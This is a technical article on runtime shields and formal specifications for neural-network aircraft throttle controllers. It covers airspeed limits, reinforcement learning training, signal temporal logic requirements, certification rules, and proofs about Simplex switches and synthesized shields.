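# Runtime shields and formal specifications for learned aircraft speed and flight control

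## Airspeed control, learned controllers and shields

A learned speed controller is a neural network that sets an aircraft's throttle to reach and hold a commanded airspeed (the setpoint). Engineers train the network, usually in a simulator, instead of writing the control law by hand. Good tracking in training doesn't guarantee that later throttle commands will meet requirements, so researchers pair the network with a shield, which checks each command during operation and changes or replaces it if it might violate a stated requirement. This is a form of runtime assurance, which uses monitors and a trusted fallback to limit what an unverified controller can do.

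Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, built such a pair for the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter. The mechanics of flight determine what this kind of shield has to protect and how much the throttle can do to protect it.

### The limits on airspeed

A wing produces lift according to

L = ½ ρ V² S C_L

where ρ is air density, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C_L a lift coefficient that grows with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It grows only up to a critical angle. Beyond that the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops quickly, which is a stall. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) teaches pilots that a stall is a matter of angle and can happen at any speed; the FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight* gives the example of a sharp pull on the controls in a dive. Speed still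 works as a stand-in, because steady flight at a lower speed needs a larger angle. Set lift equal to the load the wing must carry, take the largest available C_L, and the lower speed limit follows:

V_stall = √( 2 n W / (ρ S C_L,max) )

Here W is weight and n the load factor, meaning lift as a multiple of weight.

Almost everything under that root changes during a flight. Weight falls as fuel burns, and the stall speed falls with it. The load factor is 1 in straight and level flight and 2 in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. An aircraft that normally stalls at 50 knots will stall at 100 knots under a load factor of 4. Air density at 18,000 feet is half its sea-level value, which raises the true airspeed at the stall by about 40 percent. The indicated airspeed at the stall stays nearly the same because the cockpit indicator responds to ρV². Flaps raise C_L,max and lower the stall speed,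 so SPHAIR's *Basics, Limitations*, a Swiss course text for prospective pilots, lists a separate stall speed for the landing configuration, with flaps and landing gear down. Ice lowers C_L,max and raises the stall speed. According to the FAA, 0.8 millimetres of ice on the upper surface cuts lift by a quarter, and an iced wing also stalls at a smaller angle of attack than a clean one.

The upper speed limit has two origins, one of which is structural. Since lift rises with the square of speed, a fast enough wing can generate more force than the airframe can carry. In the FAA's sample diagram for a light aircraft, the wing can produce 1 G at 64 mph, 2 G at 92 mph and the structural limit of 4.4 G at 137 mph. Below this last speed, called the manoeuvring speed, the wing stalls before the load does damage, but above it a hard pull or a gust can bend the structure. The manoeuvring speed also changes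 with weight, according to the FAA's *V Speed Review*. The same sample aircraft has a separate redline at 225 mph, which applies whatever the load.

The other origin is the speed of sound, which falls from 661 knots at sea level to 574 knots in the cold air at 40,000 feet. Air accelerates over the top of a wing, so part of the flow becomes supersonic while the aircraft is still subsonic. Shock waves form, the flow behind them can separate, and the aircraft may buffet or pitch nose-down. Jets therefore have two maximum operating speeds, described in the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook*. VMO, given in knots, applies at low altitude, and MMO, given as a Mach number (the ratio of true airspeed to the speed of sound), applies higher up. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) forbids crews to exceed either deliberately in normal operation. Where airspeed limits for large aeroplanes depend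 on weight, weight distribution, altitude or Mach number, EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* (2003) requires a limit for each critical combination of these factors.

At high altitude, the minimum and maximum usable airspeeds converge. Pilots call this region "coffin corner" because flying slightly faster causes high-speed buffet and flying slightly slower causes low-speed buffet. In the FAA's example, a jet at 51,000 feet and Mach 0.73 flies comfortably at 1 G but may encounter low-speed buffet in a 1.4 G manoeuvre. A speed requirement in fixed knots is therefore correct only for a particular weight, configuration, altitude and load factor. A controller that stays within 5 percent of its setpoint is still unsafe if the setpoint is unsafe.

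### Throttle, pitch and the late engine

Two controls affect speed, and neither owns it. The chapter on energy in the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* starts from total mechanical energy, mgh + ½mV², the sum of a height part and a speed part. Dividing by weight and taking the rate of change gives

(T − D) V / W = dh/dt + (V/g) dV/dt

with T for thrust, D for drag and h for height. The left side is the energy the engine adds, net of what drag removes. The right side is where that energy goes, into climbing or into accelerating. The throttle governs the left side. The elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, governs the split on the right. An aircraft at 6,000 feet and 100 knots has about the same energy per unit of weight as one at 4,000 feet and 240 knots, and pitch alone can trade one state for the other.

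In level flight, dh/dt is zero and the equation reduces to dV/dt = g(T − D)/W, so the throttle alone sets the acceleration. Throttle controllers are designed for this case. Once the nose moves up or down, separate throttle and elevator controllers both change the speed and can counteract each other.

Below the speed of minimum drag, typically 1.5 to 1.6 times the stall speed in a jet, slowing down increases drag, which slows the aircraft more, so a fixed throttle setting no longer holds a speed. If full thrust only just matches drag, the aircraft can regain speed only by lowering its nose and losing height. A controller or shield that can move only the throttle cannot make that correction.

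Jet thrust also lags the throttle. Some engines need up to 10 seconds to reach full power from a low setting, according to the FAA. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) recalls that airline pilots moving to jets in the 1950s waited four to six seconds for power after a rejected landing, and that on a few occasions it came too late to prevent an accident. Thrust rises unevenly with engine speed, and going from 90 to 100 percent of maximum engine speed may add as much thrust as the engine produces in total at 70 percent. Jets are slow to decelerate too. In level flight at idle, a jet covers about a mile while losing 10 knots. A controller therefore has to act on where the airspeed is heading. If it keeps opening the throttle until the airspeed reaches its target, it will by then have ordered too much thrust, and the aircraft will overshoot.

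### Trim, inner loops and outer loops

An aircraft is in trim when the forces and turning moments on it balance, so it holds its speed and attitude without further input. The FAA's glossary describes the adjustable stabilizer, a tail surface that the pilot sets so the airplane flies "hands-off" at a given airspeed. The F-16 does not stay in trim by itself because its designers made it slightly unstable for agility. Small disturbances grow unless a control law keeps correcting them.

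A fast inner loop makes that correction, moving the control surfaces to keep the aircraft steady. A slower outer loop around it controls the aircraft to reach flight targets, such as a speed or a height. AeroBench, the open-source F-16 simulation that Beirami and Islam used, has a linear quadratic regulator as its inner loop, a standard feedback law that balances tracking error against control effort. Their network takes over only the throttle in the outer loop. Their simulation updates only true airspeed and the lagging engine power and holds every other aircraft state at straight-and-level trim, so their test leaves out the coupling with pitch.

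On a conventional aircraft, the autothrottle does this outer-loop job. The pilot selects a speed or a thrust setting, and the system moves the throttles to hold it. In speed mode it respects safety margins, so it will not hold a selected speed that is below the stall speed. Automatic speed control is an old function, but a learned controller changes where the control law comes from and therefore how engineers can show that the law is sound.

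### How reinforcement learning produces a throttle policy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each step the learner receives the state of the system and chooses an action, then receives a numerical reward and the new state. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, here a neural network. In the F-16 case, the network's inputs are the airspeed divided by the setpoint, nominally 500 feet per second (about 300 knots), and the engine power on a scale from 0 to 1. Its action is a throttle position between 0 and 1, which it chooses every tenth of a second for 60 seconds, or 600 times per simulated flight.

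The reward has three terms. The first subtracts the size of the speed error as a fraction of the setpoint. The second subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of each throttle change, to discourage jerky commands. The third adds a bonus whenever the error is within 5 percent. Beirami and Islam tuned the weights on the last two by a coarse search. Training then looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted return,

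J = E[ Σ γᵗ r_t ]

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum matters for a lagging engine: a throttle increase may earn nothing for several steps and pay off afterwards, and the return credits it all the same.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice for continuous control. PPO runs a batch of simulated flights with the current policy network, estimates which actions did better than expected, and makes those actions more probable. It also limits how much a single update can gain by changing the policy, because a large change based on one batch can ruin a policy that was working. PPO learns from the results of its actions, so it does not need the equations of flight.

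But J is an average, so a policy can score well on it and still produce rare flights that go badly. The bonus for staying within 5 percent is an incentive, and the optimiser may trade it against something else. Beirami and Islam deliberately kept their formal speed requirement out of the reward. The requirement is a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on measured quantities over time, and the shield enforces it at run time.

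After training, engineers can freeze the network's parameters or let it keep learning in flight. If they freeze them, the policy they examine before take-off is the one that flies. A policy that keeps learning may cope with conditions its training never included, but any pre-flight tests were done on an earlier version of it.

### Why people want learned controllers, and why testing does not settle their safety

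Learned controllers are attractive because aircraft speed dynamics are nonlinear. Lift varies with the square of speed, drag rises at both ends of the speed range, and thrust responds unevenly and after a delay. Designers usually handle this by working out simple control laws around many trim points and blending them. A neural network can represent one law for the whole range, and training can expose it to changing weather, worn engines or a damaged wing if the simulator models them.

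Beirami and Islam open with the claim that reinforcement learning can adapt to rapidly changing flight conditions. Their own policy was frozen, after training on the undisturbed aircraft, and it adapted only so far. Without a shield it met its requirement in all 20 runs under nominal conditions and in 12 of 20 in the harshest scenario, which combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, sensor noise, delay and a setpoint jump in mid-flight. (The harshest scenario also narrowed the permitted speed error from 5 to 2 percent, so the disturbances do not account for the whole drop.)

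More testing helps, but aviation's safety standards would require an impractical amount of it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite the commercial standard for an "extremely improbable" event, which is one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Supporting a rate that low with 95 percent confidence from failure-free flying alone would take about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. Simulated hours are easier to accumulate, but they show how the controller behaves in the simulator, which may differ from the real aircraft. Testing also leaves open how a controller behaves between the tested points. Engineers can often argue that a simple control law behaves there much as it does at neighbouring points, but they have much less basis for that argument with a large network. Some researchers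 have made progress on proving properties of neural controllers directly, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee.

### The shield in the loop

A shield moves the burden of proof to a smaller component. The signal travels around the loop like this:

sensors → network → shield → engine → aircraft → sensors

The sensors measure airspeed and engine power. The network computes a desired throttle from these measurements and the setpoint. The shield receives that command along with the measurements and checks whether the command puts the requirement at risk. If so, the shield sends a different command; otherwise it passes the original through unchanged. The engine responds after its lag, the speed changes, and the sensors measure again.

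According to Hobbs and colleagues, the shield's first objective is to keep the system within its safety constraints, and its second is to stay as close as possible to the desired command without violating those constraints. Some shields switch to a separate backup controller, and others adjust the command gradually. Hobbs and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers often use "shield" for a mechanism that is active during training, whereas the one in the F-16 study acts only in operation.

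The safety argument makes no assumption about the network, so engineers can retrain or replace it, or in principle let it learn in flight, without verifying the shield again. Hobbs and colleagues add that having a shield does not justify using a controller that engineers have no confidence in, and that the shield's guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the aircraft. The guarantee does not hold if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model.

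A shield must also account for engine lag. An aircraft decelerating with its engine at idle, a few knots above its stall speed, still satisfies the minimum-speed limit, but full throttle may no longer prevent a stall because the engine takes seconds to produce the thrust. A shield that only compares the current airspeed with the limit would intervene too late. It has to intervene while some permitted command can still keep the aircraft above the limit.

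## Writing speed requirements as formulas

A shield can check a throttle command only against a requirement that a computer can evaluate. "Hold 500 feet per second" is too vague because it omits the tolerance, start time and duration. Engineers have to specify all three when they write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL).

### Signal temporal logic

The smallest piece of an STL formula is a predicate, a condition of the form h(x_t) ≥ 0, where x_t is the measurements at time t and h is any function of them. For example, "airspeed is at least 420 ft/s" is written as V_t − 420 ≥ 0. Predicates combine through "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), which are enough to build "or" (∨) and "if... then" (→). Two more operators apply a formula φ over a time interval. G_[a,b] φ, read "always", means φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now. F_[a,b] φ, read "eventually", means φ holds at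 one or more moments in that interval.

Beirami and Islam gave their simulated F-16 throttle this requirement for a 60-second flight:

G_[50,60] ( |V_t − 500| / 500 ≤ 0.05 )

During the last 10 seconds, the airspeed must stay within 5 percent of 500 ft/s, which is a band from 475 to 525 ft/s.

Each formula also has a robustness, written ρ, which gives the margin by which a flight satisfies or violates it. The standard rules build it up from the predicates:

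| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| h(x_t) ≥ 0 | the value of h(x_t) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G_[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) in the interval |
| F_[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) in the interval |

For the F-16 formula, h is 0.05 − |V_t − 500|/500. Suppose the worst speed error in the last 10 seconds is 3 ft/s. As a fraction of the setpoint that is 0.006, so the robustness is 0.05 − 0.006 = 0.044, or 22 ft/s to spare. (Beirami and Islam's undisturbed runs averaged 0.044.)

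Suppose the aircraft holds 498 ft/s for most of those 10 seconds but drops to 470 at second 56 before recovering. G ("always") scores the window by its worst moment, so the 30 ft/s error, or 0.06, gives a robustness of 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01. If the formula used F ("eventually") instead, the best moment would set the score, and the same flight would get 0.05 − 0.004 = 0.046.

The length of the window matters as much as the width of the band. For their harsher tests, Beirami and Islam narrowed the band in stages from 5 to 2 percent and called the result stricter, but they also shortened the window from 10 seconds to 5, so neither the original formula nor the 2 percent version implies the other. For example, a flight that dips to 470 ft/s at second 52 and is back within 5 ft/s of the setpoint by second 55 violates the original formula but satisfies the 2 percent version.

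### Tracking and safety requirements

Beirami and Islam call their formula a safety requirement. It is really a tracking requirement, since it describes reaching and holding a setpoint, and for the first 50 seconds it puts no condition on speed at all. A safety requirement for the same flight would be a floor that applies throughout. Taking 420 ft/s as an illustrative minimum:

G_[0,60] ( V_t − 420 ≥ 0 )

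For example, a flight might start at 500 ft/s, slow to 400 ft/s at second 20 because the controller closes the throttle too far, and then recover to end within 3 ft/s of the setpoint. It satisfies the tracking formula with a robustness of 0.044, the same as a flight without the dip, but it violates the 420 ft/s floor with a robustness of 400 − 420 = −20 ft/s. A flight at a steady 450 ft/s clears the floor by 30 ft/s but fails the tracking formula by 0.05.

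A shield that enforces both formulas needs an order of priority because the two can conflict. If someone selects 390 ft/s, the 5 percent band runs from 370.5 to 409.5 ft/s, and every speed in it is below the floor. The designers must therefore decide in advance that the floor takes priority.

Margins joined in one formula also need to be on the same scale. Suppose an aircraft is flying 0.5 feet per second above its minimum speed, and its tracking robustness, which has already been divided by 500, is 0.044. Joining the two requirements with "and" takes the smaller number, 0.044, so a shield that tries to raise this number will work on the tracking error while the aircraft is about to fall below its minimum speed. Dividing the speed margin by 500 as well turns 0.5 into 0.001, which is now the smaller number, so the shield will work on the more urgent problem.

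### A moving floor, a deadline and a throttle limit

A fixed floor is wrong in a turn, because the stall speed grows with the square root of the load factor n. US design rules use the same relation: § 25.335, in the copy that LegalFix publishes, puts the design manoeuvring speed at no less than V_S1 √n, with V_S1 the stalling speed with flaps retracted. A floor that moves with the load factor is

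G_[0,60] ( V_t − k V_S1 √n_t ≥ 0 )

where k is a margin above the stall. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), its guidance to manufacturers, accepts a low-speed alert at about 1.13 times the reference stall speed with landing flaps. Borrow 1.13 for k and suppose V_S1 is 300 ft/s. In level flight the floor is 339 ft/s. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, where n is 2, it rises to 479 ft/s. An aircraft at 475 ft/s is then inside the tracking band and 4 ft/s below the floor. Writing the formula out also exposes a gap in it. If the pilot pushes the nose down hard enough for n to turn negative, the square root has no value, and the designers have to add a rule for that case.

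A recovery deadline uses both time operators, one inside the other:

G_[1,45] ( |V_t − V_(t−1)| ≥ 20 → F_[0,10] G_[0,5] ( |V_t − 500| / 500 ≤ 0.05 ) )

Whenever the airspeed changes by 20 ft/s or more within a second, it must return to the band within 10 seconds and then stay there for 5 seconds. The outer interval ends at second 45 so that both periods fit within the flight. If a gust at second 20 cuts the speed from 500 to 460 ft/s, returning to the band at second 26 and staying there for 5 seconds satisfies the formula, but returning only at second 32 violates it. The robustness is a margin in speed, so it doesn't measure how many seconds were left before the deadline.

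The hard part is defining a gust. The FAA's table of flight conditions describes gusts in words, from momentary changes in wind with the aircraft "in positive control at all times" to large changes that may cause a brief loss of control. The 20 ft/s threshold above is one possible interpretation. It misses a wind change that slows the aircraft by 10 ft/s every second for four seconds, even though the aircraft ends up as slow as it would after a sudden 40 ft/s loss.

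A limit on throttle movement looks simplest:

G_[0.1,60] ( |u_t − u_(t−0.1)| ≤ s )

Here u is the throttle position from 0 to 1, and s is the largest change permitted per tenth of a second. Beirami and Islam build such a limit into their shield by restricting its options to throttle positions within s of the last one. With s at 0.05, going from idle to full takes two seconds. The FAA also expects automatic thrust control to avoid sustained oscillation, which the formula doesn't rule out. A throttle that alternately moves up 0.05 and down 0.05 satisfies the formula for the whole flight, even though it travels five times its full range every 10 seconds. Another predicate is needed to forbid this, for instance one requiring total travel over the past 10 seconds to be at most 2.

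### The rule on speed under automatic control

For large aeroplanes, US law covers speed under automatic control in paragraph (h) of eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*. A flight guidance system comprises the autopilot, automatic thrust control and the flight director, which displays steering cues for the pilot. The manufacturer must provide a way to keep the airspeed within "an acceptable margin" of its normal range. It must also provide a way to prevent the system from guiding or controlling the aircraft to "an unsafe speed" if the aircraft leaves that range. This text dates from 2006 and was still current in June 2026.

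The European counterpart, EASA's CS 25.1329, has the same wording on the margin but says more directly that the system itself "must not provide guidance or control to an unsafe speed". FlightGlobal reported that the US and European authorities developed the rule together, and that the US National Transportation Safety Board had cited accidents and incidents involving large transport aircraft as the reason for change. According to the FAA, some flight guidance systems stay engaged until the aircraft has slowed to stall conditions, and relying on pilots to watch the airspeed does not give enough protection.

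A translation into STL needs some names. Let V_lo and V_hi be the ends of the normal speed range, m_lo and m_hi the acceptable margins beyond them, c_t the speed to which the system is steering the aircraft, and a_t and b_t the ends of the range of safe speeds. Then, for as long as the flight lasts:

G ( engaged → V_lo − m_lo ≤ V_t ≤ V_hi + m_hi )

G ( engaged ∧ ( V_t < V_lo ∨ V_t > V_hi ) → a_t ≤ c_t ≤ b_t )

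The margin formula is stricter than the rule. The rule requires a means of avoiding excursions, and the FAA lets a manufacturer comply with alerts alone, provided they come early enough for the pilot to act. The system may stay engaged in its current mode after the alert. If the pilot ignores a timely alert and the speed drifts past the margin, the flight violates the formula, even though the aircraft's design may comply with the rule. For a design that relies on alerts alone, a closer translation would require an alert within, say, one second of the speed leaving the normal range.

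The formula on unsafe speeds has a different weakness, because c_t does not always exist. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds a rate of climb and has no target speed, but the aircraft still slows down if the pilot selects a climb that the engines can't sustain. The FAA's guidance covers this case, so c_t has to mean the speed the aircraft will end up at, which must be predicted.

None of the symbols for margins and safe speeds has a number in the rule. FAA guidance supplies a few. VMO and MMO, the maximum operating speeds, mark the upper end of the range, and the guidance mentions six knots as an example of a margin beyond them. Small, brief excursions above VMO or MMO "by themselves are not unsafe", but the FAA does not put a number on "brief". At the low end, protection should start at a suitable margin to the stall warning, allowing for the phase of flight, turbulence and gusts,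 and designers should adjust it if the stall warning threshold changes for icing. A wide safety margin also has a cost, because the system will intervene or sound alerts when nothing is wrong, and the FAA wants designers to balance the two. EASA describes its own guidance as a supplement to the engineering and operational judgement on which any demonstration of compliance must rest. An STL formula can record that judgement exactly once somebody has made it. (Paragraph (h) also sets no permitted failure rate, which is a matter for other rules.)

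### Deriving requirements from hazards

Requirements derived from a speed limit cover only speed, but a shield can fail in other ways. Hazard analysis starts from the losses people want to prevent. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies one such method, STPA, to a hypothetical flight test. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader, while a shield prevented collisions and kept the wingman inside the permitted airspace. A safety pilot would be on board.

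They first listed five unacceptable losses, from a death to a failed test mission, and six hazards that could lead to them. They reversed each hazard to get a constraint, so "aircraft loses control" became "aircraft shall maintain control". Then they drew a diagram of every component and person that sends commands or feedback to another. They considered four ways each signal could be unsafe: it could be sent in the wrong context, not sent when needed, sent too early or too late, or kept up for too long or too short a time. For each unsafe case they found, they wrote a scenario and a requirement to prevent it.

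Three of the requirements concern the shield in ways that carry over directly to a throttle:

- The shield's output must use the units that the next component expects. Their scenario is a speed command in feet per second where the receiver expects knots. At that interface, a command of 500 ft/s would become 500 knots, or 844 ft/s.
- The shield must be able to compute its answer within a portion of the time available in each control cycle, since a correct command that arrives late may not prevent the hazard.
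- The shield must check its inputs against their recent history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the safety pilot if a value is unreasonable.

A formula about V_t would not have produced any of these, because it assumes that V_t is the true airspeed, in the right units, at the right time. Once the analysis has found the timing requirement, STL can express it. With a control cycle of a tenth of a second, G ( request → F_[0,0.05] output ) requires the shield to respond to each request within half the cycle.

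Hobbs and colleagues also wrote formulas for several "soft" constraints, which the network is trained to respect but the shield does not enforce. One requires the wingman to close on the leader at less than 10 ft/s when they are between 100 and 300 feet apart, but the printed formula gives only the relative speed and omits the comparison with 10. The prose version of another constraint allows the wingman to fly at or below the leader's altitude, while the formula requires it to be strictly below. These errors are small, and the team describes the requirements as being at an early research stage, but a shield built from the formulas would contain the same errors.

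### Checking requirements with FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is meant to catch mistakes of this kind. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic. It also explains the exact meaning in words and diagrams and lets engineers simulate the formula, as Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*. Researchers applied FRET to an aircraft engine controller in VALU3S's *UC5 Eval Criteria SCP-2/Mapping 1-4*. A sample test case there begins with the aircraft in mode M and sensor S at most R percent from its nominal value, with M, S and R still to be filled in.

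In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues used FRET on an electric aircraft that takes off on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings. The flight mode depends on airspeed. When the aircraft slows to 90 knots in wing-borne flight, it must change to a mixed mode at the next time step. When it accelerates, it returns to wing-borne flight only above 100 knots, so that it doesn't switch back and forth around a single speed.

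FRET can check whether a set of requirements is realizable, meaning that some system could satisfy all of them whatever its environment does. The first set passed this check, but in the example behaviour that came with the result, the aircraft switched directly from wing-borne flight to flight on its rotors alone at 120 knots. The team had specified when the aircraft should change mode but had forgotten to specify that it otherwise stays in its current mode. The obvious fix, a requirement beginning with "when", was also flawed. In FRET's English, such a requirement takes effect only at the moment its condition becomes true, but the aircraft has to stay in its mode for as long as the condition lasts.

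With the missing requirements in place, the team added a deadline. The aircraft starts at 120 knots, its speed changes by at most 10 knots per time step, and it must be flying on its rotors alone within 10 steps. FRET found this impossible in 10 steps but possible in 11, because slowing to 20 knots takes 10 steps and the last change of mode takes one more.

The throttle formulas could conflict in the same way. Some jet engines need up to 10 seconds to reach full power, so a 10-second recovery deadline combined with a limit on throttle movement may be impossible for any controller to satisfy. A realizability check would detect this only if the engineers specified how fast the engine responds, as Pressburger's team did with the 10 knots per step.

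FRET and two other tools generated monitors in C code from the finished requirements. The monitors run alongside the aircraft's software and call a routine chosen by the engineers when a requirement is violated, whereas a shield has to act before the violation.

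## What can be proved about a shield

How early a shield has to act depends on how quickly the aircraft can recover. We can calculate this exactly for a small example with illustrative numbers. The floor is again 420 ft/s. The aircraft loses 3 ft/s each second with the engine at idle and gains 4 ft/s each second at full thrust. Thrust follows the throttle with a lag of 2 seconds, so 2 seconds after a throttle change, thrust has moved about 63 percent of the way to its new value.

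### The margin above the floor

Suppose the engine is at idle and the throttle opens fully at time zero. The acceleration starts at −3, heads for +4 and closes the gap of 7 exponentially:

a(t) = 4 − 7 e^(−t/2)

The speed keeps falling until a(t) reaches zero, at t = 2 ln(7/4) = 1.12 seconds. Integrating the acceleration up to that moment gives the change in speed:

4 × 1.12 − 14 × (1 − 4/7) = 4.48 − 6 = −1.52 ft/s

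So the shield must open the throttle at about 421.5 ft/s or above. If it waits until the speed is 420 ft/s, the aircraft slows to 418.5 ft/s before it recovers. Any delay increases the necessary margin, because the aircraft stays at idle in the meantime. With a one-second delay, the aircraft loses another 3 ft/s, so the margin rises from 1.5 to 4.5 ft/s.

The same calculation works for other engines and starting points:

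loss = τ ( d − g ln(1 + d/g) )

Here τ is the lag, d the rate at which the aircraft is losing speed when the throttle opens, and g the rate at which it gains speed at full thrust. An aircraft losing 1 ft/s each second needs a margin of 0.2 ft/s. A shield that measures engine power can use this smaller margin, but one that measures only airspeed needs the margin for an engine at idle. As g shrinks towards zero, the loss from idle rises towards 6 ft/s. If the aircraft still slows down at full thrust, no margin is large enough.

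Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that satisfy a requirement now (the constraint set) from those in which a controller can keep satisfying it (a safe set). An aircraft at 421 ft/s with its engine at idle is in the constraint set but not in any safe set. Every proof about a shield relies on a safe set and covers only aircraft that start inside it.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the learned controller with a simple backup controller and a switch. In the speed example the backup is full throttle, and the safe set contains every combination of speed and engine power from which full throttle keeps the aircraft at or above 420. Ten times a second, the shield does the following:

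1. It reads the speed, the engine power and the network's throttle command.
2. It calculates where that command would put the aircraft a tenth of a second later.
3. If that state is in the safe set, it passes the command through. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.

Suppose the aircraft is at 430 ft/s and the network holds the throttle at idle. The speed drops by 0.3 ft/s per check. At 421.6 ft/s, the next value would be 421.3, which is too low to recover from, so the shield opens the throttle. The speed reaches a minimum of 420.1 ft/s.

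If the safe set lies inside the constraint set, the backup keeps the aircraft in the safe set from every state in it, and the aircraft starts there, then the aircraft never leaves the safe set, whatever the network commands. The proof is that at each check, either the network's command leads to another state in the set, or the shield substitutes the backup, which also leads to one.

That argument holds for the model. Breaking one assumption at a time, and leaving the shield as designed, gives these results for the same flight:

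| What is different | Assumption that fails | Lowest speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 420.1 |
| Full thrust gains 2 ft/s each second instead of 4 | Enough control authority | 419.3 |
| The engine lag is 4 s instead of 2 s | Correct model | 418.6 |
| The backup opens the throttle only to 60 percent | Verified backup | 418.6 |
| The airspeed sensor reads 2 ft/s too high | Known state | 418.3 |
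| The shield's command arrives 1 s late | Timely computation | 417.1 |

A second requirement can compromise a shield as much as a fault can. Under the throttle limit discussed earlier, 0.05 per tenth of a second, the aircraft loses 4 ft/s while recovering from idle. A switch designed on the assumption that the throttle opens instantly then lets the speed fall to 417.6 ft/s.

Full throttle is also an incomplete backup. It keeps the aircraft above its minimum speed, but if it stays on, the aircraft keeps accelerating towards its maximum speed. A usable backup would have to be a simple speed-hold law with a proof that it respects both limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought on how much of this proof designers need. One requires extensive verification of the backup controller and the switching logic. The other allows an unverified backup, and the shield uses simulation to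 check each recovery that the backup generates. If a new recovery fails the check, the shield follows the last one that passed.

Designers must also decide when the shield returns control to the network. Suppose it does so as soon as the network's command is safe again. If the network is still commanding idle, the throttle soon flips between idle and full every few cycles, with the aircraft's speed just above the floor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter can wear out actuators. A latched shield avoids it by keeping control until the aircraft meets a separate release condition, such as a speed 10 ft/s above the floor.

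### Solving a game on a finite model

A Simplex switch needs a safe set, and for the speed floor a single formula defines it. Requirements that involve flight modes or deadlines may have no such formula, but a computer can search for the set if the model has finitely many states. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) framed this search for hardware designs as a safety game between two players. One player picks the system's outputs, and the other, the environment, picks everything else. The first player wins if the system never reaches an unsafe state.

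A coarse version of the speed example is small enough to solve by hand. Round the height above the floor down to whole feet per second, let the shield decide once every two seconds, and allow only two throttle positions, closed and open. The engine is either "low", which covers anything down to idle, or "pulling", which means the aircraft is not losing speed. The environment chooses the actual loss of speed on each turn, up to the worst case that the equations allow:

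| Engine | Throttle | Most speed lost during the turn | Engine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Closed | 6 ft/s | Low |
| Low | Open | 2 ft/s | Pulling |
| Pulling | Closed | 3 ft/s | Low |
| Pulling | Open | 0 | Pulling |

The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states, which here are all speeds below the floor. It adds every state from which the environment can force the aircraft into an unsafe state, whatever the throttle does. This includes speeds of 0 or 1 ft/s above the floor when the engine is low, because the aircraft can then lose 2 ft/s even with the throttle open. The algorithm repeats this step with the enlarged set until there is nothing more to add. In this game, the first repeat adds nothing. The remaining states form the winning region, which consists of speeds at least 2 ft/s above the floor when the engine is low and all speeds at or above the floor when it is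 pulling.

The shield permits every command that is guaranteed to keep the aircraft in that region. It always allows opening the throttle. When the engine is low, it allows closing the throttle only at a height of at least 8 ft/s, because the aircraft can lose 6 ft/s and still needs 2 ft/s to recover. When the engine is pulling, the minimum is 5 ft/s.

The theorem guarantees that an aircraft starting in the winning region never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the environment does. The shield is also maximally permissive, so it blocks a command only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. Both guarantees apply to the finite model. Under the real equations, an aircraft at idle 7 ft/s above the floor can safely stay at idle for well over a second, but this shield would order full throttle because it cannot act again for two seconds. Finer steps reduce these unnecessary interventions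 but increase the number of states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game and that current methods can handle billions of states.

A wrong engine reading breaks the guarantee. Suppose the aircraft is 5 ft/s above the floor at idle, but a faulty sensor shows the engine producing thrust. The shield permits a closed throttle, and two seconds later the aircraft is 1 ft/s below the floor and still slowing. This state is outside the winning region, so the computed strategy specifies no action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends defining a fallback, such as a fixed action or the least dangerous one available.

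*Shield Synthesis* also limited how long a shield could interfere. Once a violation becomes unavoidable, the shield may depart from the original design's outputs for at most k consecutive steps. For a throttle, k can't be small, because the aircraft takes 1.12 seconds, or 12 control cycles, to stop losing speed when the throttle starts at idle. A shield limited to five cycles would return control to the network while the aircraft was still slowing.

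The worst-case view can leave no permitted command, for instance if the model allows any gust. A shield based on probabilities is less strict. It allows a command if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is below a threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. However, it checks each command without counting the risks already taken. A network that ran an independent risk of 0.1 percent at each of the 600 throttle decisions in a one-minute flight would have a 45 percent chance of falling below the floor at least once.

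The original game covers conditions on the current state, such as a minimum speed. Limits on acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) depend on several successive states. Engineers could build these limits into the model by hand, but Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) give a general construction in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*. They calculate rates of change from differences between successive states and prove that a shield enforcing a limit on the k-th rate of change needs to remember only the last k states. They also prove that for any k of two or more, there are games in which a shorter memory fails. With speed as the state, jerk is the second rate of change, so a shield enforcing a jerk limit needs the last two speeds.

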